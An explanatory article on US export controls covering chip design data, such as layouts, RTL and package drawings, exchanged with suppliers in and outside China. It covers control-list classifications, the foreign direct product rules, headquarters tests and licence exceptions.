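# Chip design data and China: how specifications are diverted and which export licences foreign suppliers must check

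## What is in a chip design specification, and which export rules apply to it?

A chip design specification is any technical document that a supplier needs to make a chip or a part that goes with it. For an AI accelerator, a processor built to train and run AI models, specifications range from the complete layout of tens of billions of transistors to a one-page drawing of the metal plate that cools them. Companies that design these chips rarely make them. Nvidia, for example, owns no chip factory. It sends its designs mainly to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), and other firms supply the memory, circuit boards and servers.

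The United States controls transfers of much of this data, sometimes even between foreign companies in two foreign countries. How strictly it does so depends largely on how much of the chip a recipient could make from the file.

### From architecture to tape-out

The design of an accelerator starts with an architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how they share memory, how fast the chip exchanges data with neighbouring chips, and how much power it may draw. At this stage the specification is mostly prose and tables, plus a software model that predicts performance. Nearly all of it stays inside the design company, though memory makers and large customers may see extracts under confidentiality agreements. A rival who obtained it would learn what to aim for but would still have to do almost all of the engineering.

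Engineers then write the logic in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The resulting text, called register-transfer level (RTL) code, resembles software source code and sets out what each block of the chip does in each clock cycle. Electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design and check chips, translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Most EDA vendors are US firms or have large US operations, which gives US law much of its reach over foreign designs.

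RTL is arguably the most valuable file in the chain because it doesn't depend on any one foundry. A skilled team that had it could redo the later steps for a different foundry. Designers therefore guard it closely and usually share it only with design-services companies, which they hire to turn the RTL or the netlist into a layout.

For the layout, EDA software places every gate and routes every wire, following the foundry's rules for its manufacturing process. The resulting design files describe the geometric shapes on each layer of the chip, usually in GDSII format or the more compact OASIS. For a large chip, they can fill hundreds of gigabytes. Once the checks pass, the designer sends the files to the foundry. Engineers call this handover the tape-out, after the magnetic tape that used to carry the data.

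The foundry turns the shapes in the design files into photomasks, the stencils through which light prints each layer onto a silicon wafer. A foundry with the right process can make the chip from these files alone, without the RTL, so they are the most sensitive thing a design company routinely sends out.

A different foundry could not use the same files directly, because the shapes fit one company's transistors and spacing rules. It would first have to work back from the layout to the netlist and then lay the chip out again. Specialists can do this, but the work is slow and the new chip may not run as fast as the original. Someone who has only a finished chip can try something similar by photographing it layer by layer under an electron microscope. The United States restricts this method by requiring an export licence for software designed to extract GDSII data, one of the items in eCFR's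 *§ 742.6 Regional stability*.

### Packaging, memory, boards and servers

The foundry's main job ends with a finished wafer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces most export controls, counts the stages from blank wafer to completed wafer as front-end production, and assembly, testing and packaging as back-end steps. US rules therefore call a foundry a "front-end fabricator". Packaging firms are usually called OSATs, for outsourced assembly and test.

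A packaging firm cuts the wafer into separate dies, mounts each one beside its memory on a thin connecting layer (the interposer), and attaches the assembly to a base that fits on a circuit board. TSMC also does much of this work. The packager needs the size of the die, a map of its many thousands of contact points and their signals, the layout of the interposer, limits on heat and bending, and test programs. An expert could infer from the map roughly where the memory channels, power supply and outside links sit, but the map does not contain the chip's logic. The packaging firm also holds the dies themselves, and working chips can be diverted without a layout.

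Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that come mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A published industry standard already covers much of what the chip designer and the memory maker must agree on. The private information is mostly speeds, temperatures and test results. Newer generations let a customer put its own logic into the bottom die of the stack. The memory maker, or the foundry it uses, then receives design data for that die.

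The maker of a circuit board gets the wiring diagram, the artwork for each copper layer and a parts list, and can reproduce the board exactly from them. These files also give the processor's pin positions, voltages, currents and link speeds, but they are close to useless for reproducing the chip.

The firms that build the server need even less information, only where the connectors go, how much the assembly weighs and what the firmware requires. A heat-sink maker can work from the package's outline and height, its heat output in watts and the highest temperature it can tolerate. Those figures may be commercially sensitive before a product launch because they give some indication of performance, but no one could build any part of the processor from them.

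### How US export rules classify a specification

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology. Under BIS's *Part 734*, "subject to the EAR" covers everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made items, including those that fall under the foreign direct product rule because of the US software, technology or equipment used to make them. Published information and non-proprietary system descriptions are not subject to the EAR. An item subject to the EAR needs a licence only if another provision requires one because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or how it will be used.

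A licence is permission from BIS for a particular transaction or set of transactions. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that Nvidia, for instance, must apply for licences to sell its H200 accelerator to Chinese companies, and that the Commerce Department decides case by case. According to congressional data cited by Reuters, nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips were approved for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. A licence to ship a finished chip does not cover sending anyone its layout, which is a separate item, termed "technology" in the EAR.

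The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* defines technology as information, in any form, necessary for the development, production or use of an item, among other activities. This includes computer-aided design files, drawings, engineering specifications, conversations and whatever a visitor can learn by looking. A layout file and a heat-sink drawing can therefore both be technology. They are treated differently at the next step, which is to find the item on the Commerce Control List.

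Two numbers on that list come up constantly:

- **3A090** covers chips above certain performance thresholds, the controlled advanced chips. It now takes in HBM as well.
- **3E001** covers technology for developing or producing many kinds of electronics. Export lawyers write "3E001 for 3A090" when they mean the part that concerns controlled advanced chips, which is the controlled design technology at issue here.

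The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090 in October 2022 and extended the existing 3E001 controls to cover the related technology. The rule also added 4A090, for computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain 3A090 chips, with the technology for these items controlled under 4E001. So a board or server design can raise a licensing question even if it reveals nothing about the processor.

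The list generally covers only "required" technology, the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance, and not every document related to a controlled chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of an imaginary product that needs a licence only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. If production techniques A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets it to 400 MHz or more, only D and E are "required".

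The RTL and design files of a controlled advanced chip clearly meet that test, but a heat-sink outline that would fit a slower chip just as well very probably does not. The hard cases include an interposer layout that gives the processor its fast path to memory, or board wiring that connects several accelerators.

BIS also uses the term "build-to-print technology" for drawings that let a capable manufacturer make a part without learning the design methods behind it. Much of what board and heat-sink makers receive fits this description, but the label alone does not exempt a drawing from the export rules.

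Technology that is subject to the EAR but is not on the control list is designated EAR99. It can go to most recipients without a licence, but some exports need one because of who the recipient is or what it will do with the data.

Destination matters just as much. The chip rules repeatedly refer to Country Group D:5, which a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes as the countries under a US arms embargo. China is one of them, and for these purposes it includes Hong Kong. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) treated Macau as a separate destination that was not subject to the China-specific requirements, but later chip rules list Macau alongside D:5 and treat it the same way.

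A foreign address does not necessarily exempt a Chinese company from the rules. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), supplying advanced AI chips requires a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The document uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where older rules use "AI". President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026, and the new term covers the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

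Finally, the US Entity List identifies foreign organisations that may not receive specified items without a licence. By October 2022 it included 28 Chinese organisations that the Bureau of Industry and Security placed under tighter restrictions in the new chip rule. Four of them were listed for involvement with supercomputers that US officials believed China was using in nuclear explosive work. For many listed companies, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. A heat-sink drawing that can go to one Shenzhen factory without a licence may therefore need one if the factory belongs to a listed company.

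### When sending or showing a file is an export

Bureau of Industry and Security definitions treat a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner" as an export, so an engineer in California who emails a layout to a packaging firm in Taiwan has exported it. If the Taiwanese firm forwards the file to a subcontractor in China, and the file is subject to the EAR, that is a reexport, a movement from one foreign country to another. If the subcontractor then passes the file to a second Chinese company or puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer under the EAR. Each of the three can require its own licence.

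When a file merely passes through a third country, such as Singapore, on its way to Shenzhen, the rules treat the transaction as an export to China.

Technology is "released" when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or learns it in conversation or in writing. Sharing a screen with an engineer in Shanghai can therefore have the same legal effect as sending the file. Similarly, anyone who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing that it will give someone unauthorised access to technology, needs the same authorisation that releasing the technology itself would require.

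Sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and nobody intentionally stores it in a D:5 country. This rule lets a company move its own files across borders or keep them on a foreign cloud server. It doesn't help a company that wants a Chinese supplier to read a drawing, because a release occurs when the supplier decrypts and reads it.

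Showing technology to a foreign national inside the United States normally counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. However, in the June 2026 text of the regulation on eCFR, the licence requirements for advanced chips and their technology do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports. Under those provisions, a Chinese citizen on a design team in California can work on an accelerator's layout without a licence, but emailing it to a colleague in Shanghai would require one.

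### Specifications into China, design files out of China

Data crosses the Chinese border in both directions, and Washington worries about different things in each.

When specifications are sent into China, the sender is typically a chip designer or server company outside the country, and the recipient is a Chinese supplier of boards, connectors, cooling parts or assembly work. Most of the information these suppliers need is relatively harmless. The danger is that China gains knowledge because a sender includes more than the job requires, or because a recipient passes the material to someone who could not have received it directly.

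Outbound design data comes from a Chinese company that has designed its own accelerator and wants a foreign foundry to make it, because the most advanced production lines are outside China. The company must send the complete design files for tape-out. The concern is that the finished chips may return to China, since the design itself is already Chinese. When the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced controls on this outbound data in 2022, it cited a history of Chinese-designed chips being diverted to support China's military modernisation.

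The 2022 rule required a licence before technology for producing controlled advanced chips could leave China, if a company headquartered there had developed the technology using software subject to US law. Later amendments changed which companies and destinations the rule covers. BIS advised firms outside China that receive such technology to "consider confirming that a license was obtained". It linked this advice to General Prohibition 10, the EAR ban on dealing with an item when one knows of a violation connected with it.

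The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licence in question. A Chinese designer may have to apply for one before sending its own work from Shanghai to a foundry abroad, and the foundry needs to check whether it did. A Chinese government permit is not a substitute. China may have its own export requirements, but under BIS rules, complying with a foreign country's law does not remove the duty to comply with the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and complying with the EAR is no defence under foreign law.

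## When does US law reach a design made outside the United States?

A Chinese designer needs a US licence to send its own layout abroad only if the layout is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and one that Chinese engineers drew in Shanghai may not be. A file outside the United States can be subject to the EAR if it originated in the country, contains US technology, or was produced with US software. Separate rules apply when the customer is on the Entity List.

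### Designs of US origin

If Nvidia engineers in California draw a layout and send it to TSMC, the file remains subject to US law on TSMC's servers in Taiwan, as does any part of it that TSMC forwards to a subcontractor. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers even items that only pass through the United States from one foreign country to another.

Origin is harder to judge when offices in several countries work on one product, and companies such as the US equipment maker Applied Materials have got it wrong.

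### Foreign designs that contain US technology

A Taiwanese or European company may design a chip itself but license some of the circuit blocks, such as the memory interface, from a US firm. The de minimis rule then determines whether US law covers the whole design, by comparing the value of the controlled US technology with the value of the foreign technology that contains it. For most destinations, including China, the design is outside the EAR under this rule if the US share is 25% or less. For the most heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10%.

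Suppose a German company's design technology is worth $20 million, of which $4 million is controlled US technology. The US share is 20%, so under this rule the design would be subject to the EAR if the company sent it to Iran, but not if it sent it to China. If the controlled US technology were worth $6 million, the share would be 30% and the design would be subject to the EAR for either destination. Only controlled content counts towards the share, which roughly means content that would itself need a licence for that destination.

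The company does this calculation itself. Before relying on the exemption for technology, it must file a one-time report with BIS. It must also keep a record of its method, including whether the values are market prices or come from comparable sales or production costs. These values can be disputed, since a circuit block licensed as part of a package may have no price of its own. The exemption does not cover foreign encryption technology that incorporates any controlled US encryption technology, which BIS treats as subject to the EAR.

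A US share below 25% doesn't settle the matter, because the foreign direct product rules ignore content and look at the tools.

### Chinese designs made with US software

The advanced computing foreign direct product rule, § 734.9(h) of the EAR, can bring a chip layout made outside the United States under US law even if the layout contains no US technology and no US company takes part in the transfer. For example, the rule can apply when a Shanghai company designs its own accelerator without licensing US circuit blocks, produces the layout with EDA software from a US vendor, and wants a Taiwanese foundry to make the chip.

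The rule applies only to controlled advanced chips (3A090), computers and assemblies containing them (4A090), the technology for both, and some chips and computers that fall under other control list entries but reach the same performance. The Shanghai layout qualifies if the chip it describes crosses the 3A090 thresholds. Using US software, however much, isn't enough on its own, so a layout for a washing-machine controller doesn't qualify.

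The layout must also be a "direct product", roughly the immediate result, of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and falls under one of 27 listed entries. One of these entries, 3D991, covers much ordinary commercial EDA software. Buying the software lawfully does not exempt the layout, because the rule depends on what the software produced.

A finished chip also meets this part of the rule if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is a direct product of listed US technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one indispensable machine may be enough. A Chinese company that did not use US EDA software could therefore keep its layout outside § 734.9(h) but have its finished chips fall within it. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) treats all Chinese-designed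 chips in the 3A090 category as "likely" subject to the EAR for one reason or the other.

If the product and the tools both qualify, the rule applies when either the item's destination or its developer also qualifies.

The destinations that bring a foreign-made item under US law have changed repeatedly. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, as they stood in November 2024, covered items going to certain country groups, or to any company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), extended this to any location worldwide, and that wording was still in the regulation in April 2026. BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule in November 2026 and replaced its worldwide licence requirement with more targeted controls, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The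 Cloud* (2026).

For Chinese designs the developer ground matters more, and its wording was the same in November 2024 and April 2026. It covers technology for producing a mask, wafer or die if the company that developed it, or that company's ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. This ground applies wherever the technology is sent, so the Shanghai company's layout meets it whether it goes to Taiwan or to a Chinese foundry in the same city.

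Both grounds require "knowledge". Gibson Dunn's *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022) explains that this means actual knowledge or awareness of a high probability, and that wilful blindness can help to prove such awareness. A Chinese designer knows who developed its own layout, but a foreign foundry, particularly one that receives the order through an intermediary, may have to find out before it can tell whether the file needed a licence for export from China.

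### Which chips cross the 3A090 thresholds?

BIS (2023) rewrote entry 3A090 in October 2023, partly to simplify the calculations. The 2022 version had also required a fast connection to other chips, and Nvidia had responded by selling versions with slower connections in China. The new version dropped that condition and relies on two numbers, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density:

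TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Data sheets usually count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In that case, the calculation is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The die area includes only dies made with non-planar transistors.

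| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Below a TPP of 4,800, the entry covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres. High-bandwidth memory has its own threshold in 3A090.c.

The density test stops a designer from avoiding the control by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones, each with a TPP under 4,800. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a 300 mm² die has a density of about 6.7 and falls under 3A090.a. If the die were 800 mm² with the same TPP, the density would be 2.5 and neither paragraph would cover the chip.

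Nvidia's H100 doesn't need the density test. The company's data sheet lists about 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the most powerful version, but that figure assumes the chip can skip many zeros in the data. The export rule counts performance without this shortcut, which is half as much, or about 989 trillion. That is 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, so:

2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

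The result is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The TPP is about the same at 8 bits, because the chip does twice as many operations at half the bit length. As a rough check, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 TPP per chip.

For Huawei's Ascend 910C, the input comes from a 2025 paper by Huawei engineers and others, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. It gives 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each of the chip's two processor dies, or 752 trillion in all. Half of that is 376 trillion multiply-accumulate steps:

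2 × 376 × 16 = 12,032

The 910C is therefore also far above the threshold. Even one of its dies would have a TPP of 6,016, so a foundry that received the layout of a single die would still be handling controlled design technology. These figures are theoretical peaks, which the rule uses even though they are a poor guide to how well either chip runs real software.

### Huawei and other companies on the Entity List

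Chips below these thresholds are outside § 734.9(h), but the Entity List product rules can still apply to them. BIS developed these rules after its early attempts to cut Huawei off from US-origin goods left the company with other sources of supply. The licence requirement for companies marked "Footnote 1" on the Entity List dates from August 2020, according to BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*. In February 2022, Global Compliance News' *United States BIS issues final rule to clarify reorganize and correct* described the rule as targeting Huawei entities.

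The tool test resembles the one in § 734.9(h). A foreign-made item meets it if the item is a direct product of listed technology or software subject to the EAR, or if it came from a plant whose essential equipment is a direct product of listed US technology or software. The rule applies only if the supplier also knows that a Footnote 1 company is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into, or be used to develop or produce, something the company makes, buys or orders.

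This test applies regardless of the chip's performance. A power-management chip that a Taiwanese company designs for a Huawei phone can be subject to the EAR, and so can an unfinished wafer. A board layout can be too, if the software that produced it falls under one of the listed entries. For a component maker, the test covers a much wider range of products than § 734.9(h), but far fewer customers.

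Footnote 4 works almost the same way. BIS introduced it for the 28 Chinese organisations in the October 2022 chip rule, and its list of relevant tools also includes encryption software and technology. Under a related rule, an item made with listed US tools is subject to the EAR if the supplier knows it will help to design, build or maintain a supercomputer in China or Macau, or a part for one. This applies even if the item has nothing to do with a controlled advanced chip. Gibson Dunn noted in 2022 that many kinds of advanced chip could reach the computing density in BIS's definition of a supercomputer.

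A component can be subject to the EAR under an Entity List rule without making the larger foreign product that contains it subject to the EAR. BIS says the manufacturer must assess the larger product separately, under the other product rules and the de minimis rule.

### Where a company has its headquarters

The rules depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot avoid them by ordering chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS added this headquarters test to the licence requirements for advanced chips in November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the test to another part of the regulations in January 2025, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. Some exporters then wondered whether the older headquarters requirement had lapsed as well.

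BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, said that exporters still needed a licence to supply advanced computing chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. National Law Review (2026) gave Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia as examples. On 17 June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance also covers computers and other products containing 3A090.a chips. The guidance did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

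The May guidance concerns chips and computers and doesn't mention design files. The headquarters test for design files comes from § 734.9(h) itself. If a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary develops an accelerator layout with US EDA software, the layout meets the developer test, as it would if engineers in Shanghai had drawn it.

The guidance gives no ownership percentage and does not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent". A wholly owned subsidiary is easy to classify, but a start-up that moved its head office from Beijing to Singapore and kept its Chinese investors and engineers is much harder. A foundry could reasonably want BIS's view before accepting the start-up's files.

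BIS's 50% rule would extend Entity List restrictions to foreign companies that are at least half owned by listed companies. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes add up, so two listed companies holding 30% and 20% of a third company would together bring it under the rule. The ownership language is already in § 734.9(e), but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The headquarters test, by contrast, is in force now and applies to Chinese companies that are on no list.

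Under the headquarters approach, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary can even face stricter treatment than its head office. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of H200 sales to China on certain conditions, but kept a presumption of denial for sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. BIS extended the headquarters approach again in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power.

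### Does this stretch US jurisdiction too far?

Countries normally regulate what happens on their territory or what their own nationals do. Neither applies to the United States when a Shanghai company sends its own layout to a Taiwanese foundry. The only US connection is the software the company's engineers used, perhaps with a valid licence from the vendor. Critics can say that, by the same logic, a country that makes typewriters could control where novels written on them are sent. Gibson Dunn placed foreign direct product rules "at the farthest end" of US efforts to apply export controls abroad. BIS can also notify an individual company that particular foreign-made items are subject to these rules.

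The rules have also drawn practical objections. In comments on the 2022 controls, one respondent told BIS that smaller firms and foreign multinationals might not know whether they were complying, or might give up lawful trade to be safe. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace the US products the rules excluded. If that happened with EDA software, the United States would lose sales and eventually the jurisdiction over foreign-made designs that it gets from their use of US software.

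The United States justifies its controls mainly on security grounds. BIS argued in 2023 that advanced chips can train AI models that improve surveillance systems and weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and that China wants such models in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. A control that stopped at the US border would be easy to avoid, since hardly any of the leading production lines are in the United States. BIS said it shared the concern about unilateral controls and intended to keep them as focused as possible. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes BIS to regulate exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries of items subject to US jurisdiction.

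Supporters can add that nobody has to use US software, and that a government can attach conditions to a product's export just as a vendor can attach conditions to the product. This answers the typewriter comparison better than the security argument, which explains why Washington wants the power but not why anyone else should accept it. The answer is still partial, because a designer of leading-edge chips has few real alternatives to US tools. The 2018 Act doesn't complete it either, because the Act authorises BIS to act within US jurisdiction but cannot decide for Taiwan or China how far that jurisdiction extends.

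The United States defers to other governments' controls in one area, chipmaking equipment. US law normally covers certain foreign-made equipment bound for advanced chip production if it contains any controlled US content. BIS waives this zero threshold if the country that first exported the equipment also controls it, and notes that Japan and the Netherlands added such equipment to their own control lists in 2023 and 2024. Section 734.9(h) has no similar exception for design files.

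## When may chip specifications lawfully be sent to component makers in China?

A US chip designer can usually send a Chinese factory a heat-sink drawing or the outline of a chip package without a US licence, but needs one to send controlled design technology, such as the layout of an advanced accelerator. Between 2022 and 2025, with a gap of several months, BIS let foreign-owned plants in China receive such technology for assembly and testing under temporary general licences. The main licence expired at the end of 2025, and the remaining manufacturing exception does not allow exports to China.

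### Chinese parts in US systems

China makes many of the parts around an AI processor, even when the processor comes from Taiwan. In 2025, Victory Giant Technology of Huizhou supplied circuit boards for Nvidia's AI servers. Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink were among the world's largest makers of optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light so that servers can exchange data over fibre. Their customers included large US technology companies. All three firms needed to see some of their customers' specifications to make parts that fit.

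When it introduced the chip controls in October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that they might disrupt supply chains involving China. It asked companies how much they depended on Chinese firms and what they were doing to reduce that dependence. It also expected the controls on advanced chips, computers and related data to add about 1,600 licence applications a year.

### Which specifications need no licence?

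Published specifications are the easiest to send lawfully. Under the EAR, information is published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, as with an interface standard that anyone can download or buy. A designer can send that standard to a Chinese board maker even if the finished board will carry a controlled advanced chip. A supplement to the standard that the designer writes and shares under a confidentiality agreement isn't published, so the designer has to classify it.

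Private data can still fall outside the chip controls if it is not "required" for the controlled performance. A drawing of the package's outline and contact positions is very probably not "required", because a much slower chip could use an identical package. The drawing's content alone should therefore not make a licence necessary.

Circuit boards are harder to classify, because entry 4A090 covers an assembly simply for containing a controlled advanced chip. An exporter can argue that copper wiring adds nothing to a chip's total processing performance, so a board drawing can't be "required". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could answer that carrying such a chip is itself the controlled characteristic, and that the board's power supply and fast links let the chip work there. The exporter's argument seems stronger for a simple board with one processor than for a dense board that connects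 eight. An unsure company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether a particular transaction needs a licence, but BIS warns that its answer does not commit it to granting one later.

The 2022 rule put a tier of slower computing chips under entry 3A991.p of the control list and the technology for them, including design files, under 3E991. The rule controls both only for anti-terrorism reasons. Those controls require a licence for destinations such as Iran and North Korea, but not for China.

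Even harmless data can need a licence because of how the recipient will use it. Under the same 2022 rule, a sender needed a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the sender knew it would help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese plant that made advanced chips. A drawing that can go to a board factory without a licence may therefore need one if it goes to a chip factory.

### The temporary licences and the manufacturing exception

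A company that wants to send controlled design technology abroad for manufacturing needs either an individual licence, where the rules require one, or a general permission that covers the transfer. The ordinary exceptions in the 2022 rule were little help to manufacturers. They covered repairs, replacement parts and software updates for products already lawfully exported, along with shipments to US government agencies. BIS has created three general permissions for manufacturing, the first of them in the 2022 rule itself. All of them cover controlled design technology as well as chips:

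| Permission | In force | Work allowed | Inside China? | For Chinese-owned firms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary general licence of 2022 | 21 October 2022 to 7 April 2023 | Assembly, testing, distribution and similar work | Yes | No |
| Temporary general licence of 2023 | 17 November 2023 to 31 December 2025 | The same | Yes | No |
| License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing | Since January 2025 | Development, production and storage | No | No |

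Under the 2022 licence, ownership mattered more than location. A Taiwanese company's plant in Suzhou could receive controlled test data, but a Chinese-owned plant nearby could not. The wording left some doubt about whether the ownership condition applied to the sender or the plant. The law firm Pillsbury (2022) read it as applying to the plant, and the 2023 version made that explicit.

The products also had to leave China, because BIS meant the licence to protect supply chains that ended with customers elsewhere. The licence excluded end users and ultimate consignees in China. Before each transfer, the sender had to record the recipient's name, physical address in China and headquarters location. The licence did not override the Entity List.

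BIS intended the 2022 licence to give companies time to adjust. After it lapsed in April 2023, companies needed individual licences for the same work, and BIS generally reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, except for some involving chipmaking equipment. Seven months later, BIS issued a successor as part of General Order No. 4, with stricter limits on where the products could ultimately go. They could not be destined for China, most other countries covered by the chip controls, or a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere else. For example, a plant in Suzhou could test accelerators for a US data centre, but not for a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore.

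Chinese companies could not avoid the ownership condition by hiring a foreign-owned plant. According to the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the licence did not cover development or production at the direction of a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China.

The same order contained a more generous licence for parts of chipmaking equipment. The company directing the work had to be from the United States or certain allied countries and could not have majority Chinese ownership. The order set no ownership test for the factory, so a Chinese-owned factory could apparently make these parts for a US customer. This licence covered only items that BIS controlled solely for anti-terrorism reasons. BIS therefore trusted foreign customers to supervise Chinese factories for less sensitive technology, but not for advanced chips.

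It is unclear whether exporters can still use the general licence for high-bandwidth memory and its technology. A notice to users of the US electronic export filing system, *REVISION BIS LICENSE TYPE C65* (2024), gave 31 December 2025 as the last date for using the general licence for advanced processors and their technology, and allowed another year for the memory licence. A May 2026 copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736* has only the word "Reserved" where both licences used to be.

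The most likely explanation is that the paragraph was deleted automatically. BIS had set the 2023 amendment that created the licence to lapse on 1 January 2026, and the later extension for memory may have disappeared with it. Another general order in the same document still refers to the list of items in the deleted paragraph, which suggests that the reference was overlooked. A memory supplier would be unwise to rely on the December 2026 date without asking BIS.

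License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) allows more kinds of work than the temporary licences did, but in fewer places. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.28 License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)*, in its February 2025 wording, lets private companies receive controlled chips and technology for development and production as well as storage. It excludes exports to Macau and Country Group D:5, and any transaction in which the ultimate consignee or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a US-owned test plant in Suzhou that could have used the 2023 licence cannot use ACM.

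Users of the exception must keep records that account for the controlled items entering and leaving each facility, and update them at least every six months. The recipient cannot be a company controlled by a non-US government. For the most powerful processors, those in 3A090.a, the designer must also be approved by BIS or meet its criteria for authorisation. The February 2025 text does not apply this condition to design technology.

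BIS introduced ACM in the AI Diffusion Rule and kept it when rescinding most of that rule on 19 November 2026. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the advanced computing foreign direct product rule. Foreign-made designs can therefore remain subject to US law even when they are sent to countries for which no licence is required.

Since the start of 2026, a company has generally needed an individual licence to send controlled processor technology to a plant in China, whoever owns the plant. A&O Shearman says most such applications face a presumption of denial under the November rule, with case-by-case review for certain lower-performance items.

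### From California to Taiwan to China

Suppose a company in California has designed an accelerator far above the 3A090 thresholds. It sends a package drawing to a Taiwanese company that will assemble processor modules, and the Taiwanese company forwards the drawing to a Chinese-owned board maker in Dongguan. The drawing shows the package's outline and height, the position of each contact and the voltage or signal it carries, but none of the circuits inside.

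The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability* lists the facts that determine each company's obligations, starting with the item's classification. The designer knows the chip best, so it should classify the drawing and tell the assembler the result. We assume here that the designer correctly finds that nothing in the drawing is "required" for the controlled performance.

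Sending the drawing to Taiwan is an export for which the designer is responsible, but it needs no licence. But if the Taiwanese company only passed the drawing along, the designer would count as exporting to China under the rules and would itself have to check the board maker.

Forwarding the drawing to Dongguan is a reexport, so the Taiwanese company is responsible for determining whether it needs a licence. The drawing's content doesn't require one, but the company must check what the boards are for and whether the board maker is on the Entity List, since a listing could mean a licence is required.

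The designer may still be liable if it knowingly takes part in an unlawful reexport from Taiwan. In 2022 BIS suggested that companies selling through an intermediary that could not yet name the final customer get a written undertaking from it. The intermediary would agree either to report the end user once known or to check the end use and apply for any necessary licence itself. BIS was writing about chipmaking and supercomputer controls, but a designer could put the same undertaking in its contract with the assembler.

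If the board maker then gives the drawing to a plating shop in China, that is an in-country transfer. The board maker has to make the same checks on the plating shop, even though both companies are Chinese.

If the designer sends the accelerator's full design files instead of the package drawing, it is sending controlled design technology. It can still send the files to Taiwan without a licence, provided the recipient has no Chinese parent and no other restriction applies. Taiwan is outside the country-based requirement that A&O Shearman describes, which covers Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from certain partner countries, as well as the United Arab Emirates and five countries that BIS added in November.

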